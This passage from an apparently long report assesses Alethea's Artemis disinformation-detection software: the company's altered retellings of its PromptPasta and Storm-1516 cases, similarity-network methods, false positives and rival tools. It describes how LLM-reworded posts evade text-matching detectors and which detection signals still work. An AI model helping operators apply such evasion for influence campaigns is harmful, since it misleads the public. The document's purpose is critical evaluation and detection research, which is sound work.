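Alethea has since retold the PromptPasta and Storm-1516 cases on other pages, and several details have changed in its favor. Alethea's *How the Epstein Files Blew Up a Pro-Trump AI Bot Network* is about coverage in *Rolling Stone*. Alethea's *Storm-1516* summarizes the ranch case, and two other pages summarize PromptPasta and the drug-company accounts.

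| Detail | Original investigation | Later page |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the 400 accounts | Alethea identified them, and Artemis detected some of the coordination | Artemis "uncovered" them (*Rolling Stone* page) |
| Behavior after the Epstein announcement | Accounts took opposite sides but replied only to posts from outside the network | The bots argued with one another (*Rolling Stone* page) |
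| Speed of replies | Often 5 to 15 minutes, at times as little as one | Less than a minute (PromptPasta and drug-company summaries) |
| Recognition of the accounts behind the ranch story | Artemis had labels on them from earlier campaigns | Artemis identified them "at the moment of first post" (Storm-1516 summary) |

The change to the ranch case matters most. The original account contains no alert from Artemis about @Its_the_Dr at 11:42 a.m., and the summary leaves out Gnida Project. An alert at that time would have beaten Gnida Project by two hours and given Alethea evidence of early warning.

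The error about reply speed could mislead a customer. Alethea advises heads of communications to look for "sub-minute response times" as a sign of PromptPasta. Anyone who followed that advice would miss most of the replies in the network that gave the technique its name. *Pharma bot network* (2025) also claims that Alethea's intelligence lets organizations detect such activity "at the point of batch creation", but neither PromptPasta investigation includes an example of this.

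Alethea has also been less careful about who ran the PromptPasta accounts. In its original report, it did not link them to any specific actor or to foreign influence. But on a page about a Politico article, Alethea writes that experts quoted in the article saw the network as a clear example of disinformation "emerging from state actors". It does not mention there that its own investigation left the question open.

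According to The Insider, the Bot Blocker Project believes the United States has become one of the first G7 countries to use bots at home outside an election campaign. The evidence in the article is mostly about whom the accounts praised and attacked. This does not identify the operator, because a government contractor, a wealthy supporter or a foreign state could have chosen the same targets.

The website with the three summaries also has a page where Alethea instructs AI systems on how to describe and cite the company, so chatbots may repeat the altered versions.

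### Outside evidence on Artemis itself

The outside researchers confirmed that two of the campaigns existed, but they didn't test Artemis. Alethea notes in *Trump's Epstein Contradictions Befuddle Programming Meant to Mimic MAGA* that NBC News first reported the company's findings on the bot network and that Rachel Maddow then discussed them on MSNBC. This coverage suggests that journalists took the research seriously, but not that they checked how the software performed.

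Alethea lists accuracy among the product's strengths but gives no figure, and it does not appear to have published any error rates. User reviews do not yet help in assessing its accuracy. Artemis has none on Gartner's site, though this reflects the market more than the product, because 13 of the 14 other products listed there in May 2026 had none either. The exception was Blackbird.AI, with three ratings. *Alethea Artemis Reviews*, a listing on the review site G2, showed no ratings in June 2026.

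Alethea also chose which investigations to publish. All four concern campaigns that it judged to be fake, and a company has little reason to publicize cases where its software wrongly flagged real people as a campaign. Cases like these, however many are published, cannot show how often Artemis raises false alarms.

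## How does Artemis compare with other ways of detecting coordination?

Academic researchers look for coordination by comparing accounts' behavior mathematically. Social media platforms and AI developers search their own records, and public investigators build cases from evidence anyone can look up. Several companies also sell products similar to Artemis.

| Approach | Data | What it publishes | How outsiders can test it | Main weakness |
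|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic similarity networks | Public posts and datasets released by platforms | Methods, error rates and often code | Rerun the method on labeled campaigns | Busy or like-minded accounts can look coordinated |
| Platforms and AI developers | Logins, devices, deleted posts or prompts | Summaries of campaigns they removed | Rarely possible, because the records are private | Each company sees only its own service |
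| Public investigators | Public posts, archived pages and website records | Case reports and sometimes code | Check the evidence in each case | Cases don't show how many campaigns they missed |
| Artemis and its rivals | Posts and web pages from many sites | Selected cases | Run a trial as a customer | Buyers can't easily compare error rates |

### How a similarity network works

A similarity network is a graph that links two accounts when their behavior is more alike than a set threshold. Researchers usually build one in five steps:

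1. Choose a behavior, such as replying to posts, sharing links or using hashtags.
2. Represent each account as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each position stands for one post, with a 1 if the account replied to it and a 0 if it didn't.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of vectors is.
4. Keep only the links above the threshold.
5. Look for clusters of linked accounts.

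The usual measure in the third step is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

When the vectors contain only ones and zeros, a · b is the number of posts that both accounts replied to. The length of each vector, |a| or |b|, is the square root of the number of posts that account replied to. Suppose two accounts each reply to 20 posts and have 15 of them in common. Their score is 15 / (√20 × √20) = 15/20 = 0.75. If they had only two posts in common, their score would be 2/20 = 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 would link the accounts in the first case but not the second.

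Researchers often give more weight to rare items, because thousands of strangers may reply to a president's post. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) weights each item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a post that 5,000 replied to gets a weight of 1.1, and one that ten replied to gets 6.9.

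Even with these weights, the meaning of a score depends on how active the accounts are. Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts in data from a Cuban campaign that both scored about 0.74 for hashtag use. They then simulated accounts that were equally active but chose hashtags at random, with popular ones more likely. Fewer than 1% of simulated pairs matched the score of the quieter pair, but more than 90% matched that of the busier pair. The typical score expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 for those with 500. A fixed threshold would therefore flag many people just for posting a lot.

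The researchers tested this method on nine campaigns that platforms had identified, along with ordinary accounts that posted about related topics on similar dates. They measured AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it tended to rank the ordinary accounts as more suspicious. The test also left out about half of the campaign accounts because they had too little activity to compare.

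Finding a cluster of accounts is, by itself, weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined seven behaviors across 26 labeled campaigns. In one analysis, which adjusted for the hours each account was usually active, they predicted that 51 combinations of campaign and behavior would be too faint to detect. Their search still found a statistically significant cluster in 47 of these, but the typical cluster contained almost none of the campaign's accounts.

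Combining behaviors helped less than the researchers' theory predicted. On average, two accounts could be compared on only 1.3 of the seven behaviors, and members of the same campaign often used different ones. When the researchers combined all seven, they found clusters of mostly ordinary accounts.

### When a language model writes the posts

Rewording replies with an LLM defeats a search for identical text, but it doesn't hide which posts an account replies to. The replies still have to appear where the operator's intended audience will read them. The pair that scored 0.75 would get the same score even if their replies had no words in common. Comparing reply targets could therefore help detect a network like PromptPasta, whose accounts posted only replies. An operator could give each account different targets, but then fewer accounts would appear under any one post.

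Timing can also reveal coordination when accounts reword their posts, although investigators have to decide how close together two posts must be to count as a match. According to *Setting the clock* (2026), short windows tend to produce fewer false matches but miss slower accounts. Longer windows catch more of the campaign, but also ordinary people who repost the same content later.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested five kinds of detector on campaigns written by an LLM. They started with real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. They then added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. Every invented channel imitated a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most versions, it also published four campaign posts a day.

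| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Channels share one link | 1.00 | No shared link | About chance |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Words and phrases | Reworded story with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumor without them | 0.74–0.80 |
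| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One post a day about a vague rumor | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meanings worked best, even when half the channels posted in Russian and half in English. But the AUC in the bottom right of the table overstates the result. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one of the campaign's ten channels.

False positives also rose sharply for these quiet campaigns. In the hardest version, where each channel retold the rumor in its own style, the detector had to flag an average of 16.6% of the real channels to catch 80% of the campaign's channels. With 195 real channels, that would be about 32 wrong flags for every eight correct ones. The detector wrongly flagged 29% of channels that compile news from public sources and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones.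 These percentages are rough because some of the groups were small.

Like these channels, the PromptPasta accounts each posted about once a day, but they should be easier to find because they didn't mix ordinary posts with coordinated ones. The test covered Telegram channels rather than individual accounts on X, so its error rates don't apply directly to Artemis.

### Fans, activists and newsrooms

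*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that this kind of detection assumes genuine users usually behave somewhat differently from one another. A fan club that agrees on a posting time and a hashtag breaks that assumption, as does a company that posts the same article on several pages.

In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) studied posts about the US election and flagged 16 Facebook accounts for publishing very similar text. A manual check showed that all 16 belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network. The accounts were coordinated, but they were a news organization's own pages. The method also selects accounts partly by rank, taking the most central 0.5% in the network, so it can flag accounts even when there is no campaign.

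One response is to compare suspicious accounts with ordinary ones. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues that revisited claims that different states had coordinated their campaigns. The statistical evidence for this disappeared once the comparison included ordinary accounts. But a fan club would still look suspicious next to a control group of unconnected people, because its members do behave differently from them.

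Another response is to look separately for deception. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have been good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination. Stolen photos or false names can help reveal deception, but other clues are ambiguous. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), for example, 21 of 68 accounts in a suspected campaign had usernames made up of "user" and a long number. TikTok assigns names like these automatically, so some genuine users have them too. The accounts' synchronized posts, identical content and synthetic voices were stronger evidence.

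People whom a campaign has persuaded are even harder to tell apart from its members. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which an LLM played both the campaign and the ordinary channels. Some ordinary channels saw the campaign's posts and began repeating its story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them. None of the detectors worked well in this simulation, mainly because the LLM made the ordinary channels sound alike. As more people use LLMs to write their posts, real platforms could become harder to monitor for the same reason.

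Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, warn that false positives can silence activists. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend that a person review the flags and that users of a detector check its error rate for each political community. Checking error rates this way would also be useful for Artemis, since a company facing a boycott may be tempted to believe its critics are fake.

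### What platforms and AI developers can see

A social media platform can see the device and network address behind a login, the phone number or email address behind an account, and deleted posts. If 50 seemingly unrelated accounts log in from one phone, the platform can link them without comparing their wording. Outsiders such as Alethea normally have to infer a common operator from what the accounts do in public.

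Platforms sometimes share part of this evidence. In 2021, Twitter released data on 277 accounts that it had removed for spreading the Venezuelan government's messages, and reported that many had posted through custom-built apps. Researchers have since tested whether the app used to publish a post can signal coordination. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that all posted through twittbot.net, a bot platform.

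AI developers can see the prompts that users type into their services. A request for 50 different replies praising a politician would reveal a plan that no single reply shows. In the PromptPasta case, Google may have had records that could confirm whether the operator used Gemini, while Alethea had only an error message as evidence. But a developer has no such records if the operator runs a downloadable model privately. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used one such model, Qwen2.5-72B, to write their test campaigns.

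Meta and OpenAI publish reports about campaigns they have removed, but readers can't inspect the login records or prompts behind the findings. This also makes academic tests somewhat uncertain, because researchers often use the accounts platforms removed as their known examples of coordination. Accounts from any campaign a platform missed may be labeled as ordinary. Iannucci and colleagues also suspect that the labeled campaigns were unusually easy to detect because their timing differed so clearly from that of other accounts.

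Outside monitoring is most useful when a campaign crosses platforms. As the ranch story spread, each company could see only the activity on its own service. Cinus and colleagues followed links shared on X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024. They found connected groups on X and Telegram that promoted partisan websites and seven sites affiliated with the Russian state. They could not calculate an error rate for these groups because nobody had an independent list of which accounts were working together.

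Artemis covers more platforms than that study did, which should help it follow a story from one to the next. This matters on Telegram, for example, which moderates little and publishes no data on the accounts it removes. But Alethea still depends on a platform's cooperation for evidence that only the platform holds.

### VIGINUM's public evidence

VIGINUM is a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online. Its parent body, the SGDSN, released its report on Storm-1516, the campaign behind the ranch story, in May 2025. The report covers 77 operations. The French Foreign Ministry used the findings to condemn Russia publicly the same day in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025).

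Readers can check much of the evidence in VIGINUM's report, which links to archived copies of many posts and lists the operations and web domains involved. Three YouTube accounts that posted different false stories in September 2023 had all been created on September 30, 2022, so VIGINUM suspected that the operators had bought them from one supplier. VIGINUM also connected a fake website for a French political coalition to a known network of false news sites, partly through the internet addresses that hosted them.

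Software that compares accounts would miss some of the evidence. The person behind one established X account admitted receiving $100 for posting a video about illegal voting. A real person's account may show none of the usual signs of a fake one, even when that person is paid to post. VIGINUM also found throwaway accounts in 45 of the 77 operations and noted that platforms had suspended few of them, even after journalists exposed dozens.

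Other investigators can use the same methods. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) applied website forensics and social media analysis to 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia. But public evidence doesn't always identify an operator. In June 2026, VIGINUM reported on Rokh Solis, a campaign that targeted France's municipal elections. According to IRIS (2026), a French think tank, VIGINUM relied partly on website metadata and the location of some accounts in Israel. It judged only that the campaign might share features with the work of Blackcore, an Israeli influence company.

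VIGINUM has also released a free text-matching tool called D3lta. *Unmasking information manipulation* (Richard, Giordani and colleagues, 2023), written by the agency's researchers, explains how the tool compares two posts. D3lta converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, identifies its language, and counts how many characters would have to change to turn one post into the other. It labels posts with nearly the same characters as copypasta. If only the meaning matches, it labels the pair a rewording when the language is the same and a translation when it isn't.

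The researchers tested this method on 12,000 pairs of texts, most of them created with ChatGPT or a translation program. It correctly classified more than 98% of translations and unrelated pairs, and more than 93% of copypasta and rewordings. Even a small error rate would matter in practice, because 1,000 posts form about 500,000 pairs. The researchers used a stricter threshold when they tested the method on real posts. Those posts came only from the Venezuelan accounts that Twitter had already removed, so the test couldn't show how often the method would flag genuine users.

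VIGINUM's *D3lta* is public, so anyone can check it for mistakes. An example on its code page labels the French sentences for "Cats are grey" and "Cats are not grey" as copypasta because they have almost the same letters, even though their meanings are opposite. An investigator who relied on the label alone could confuse people denying a rumor with people spreading it. Alethea hasn't released Artemis's models, so outsiders can't check them for similar errors.

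### Rival products

Alethea's buyer's guide lists Graphika, Cyabra, Blackbird.AI and PeakMetrics as direct competitors. It groups products by whether their main strength is tracking narratives, detecting fake accounts, analyzing images and other media, or searching the dark web, but it doesn't identify which company has which strength.

These differences would complicate any comparison, because two tools could give different results and both be right. In the example of the singer's fan club, a tool for detecting fake accounts should flag the marketing agency's invented fans and ignore the real ones, while a tool for tracking narratives should report what both groups are posting.

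The criteria in Alethea's guide suit Alethea, although the company calls the guide "vendor-neutral". The guide suggests asking for published case studies to judge how well a vendor identifies the people behind a campaign. Its examples are Doppelgänger, Storm-1516 and PromptPasta, and Alethea has published work on all three. Its example of a specialist partner for deepfakes is Reality Defender, Alethea's own partner. Accuracy is not one of the seven criteria, but the guide tells buyers to examine false positives during a trial.

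No independent test appears to have compared Artemis with any of these products, so there is no sound basis for ranking them. A buyer could adapt Antonakaki and Ioannidis's design by adding invented campaigns to a collection of real posts and asking each vendor to analyze it. Including posts from a real fan club or boycott would also show which products mistake open organizing for deception.
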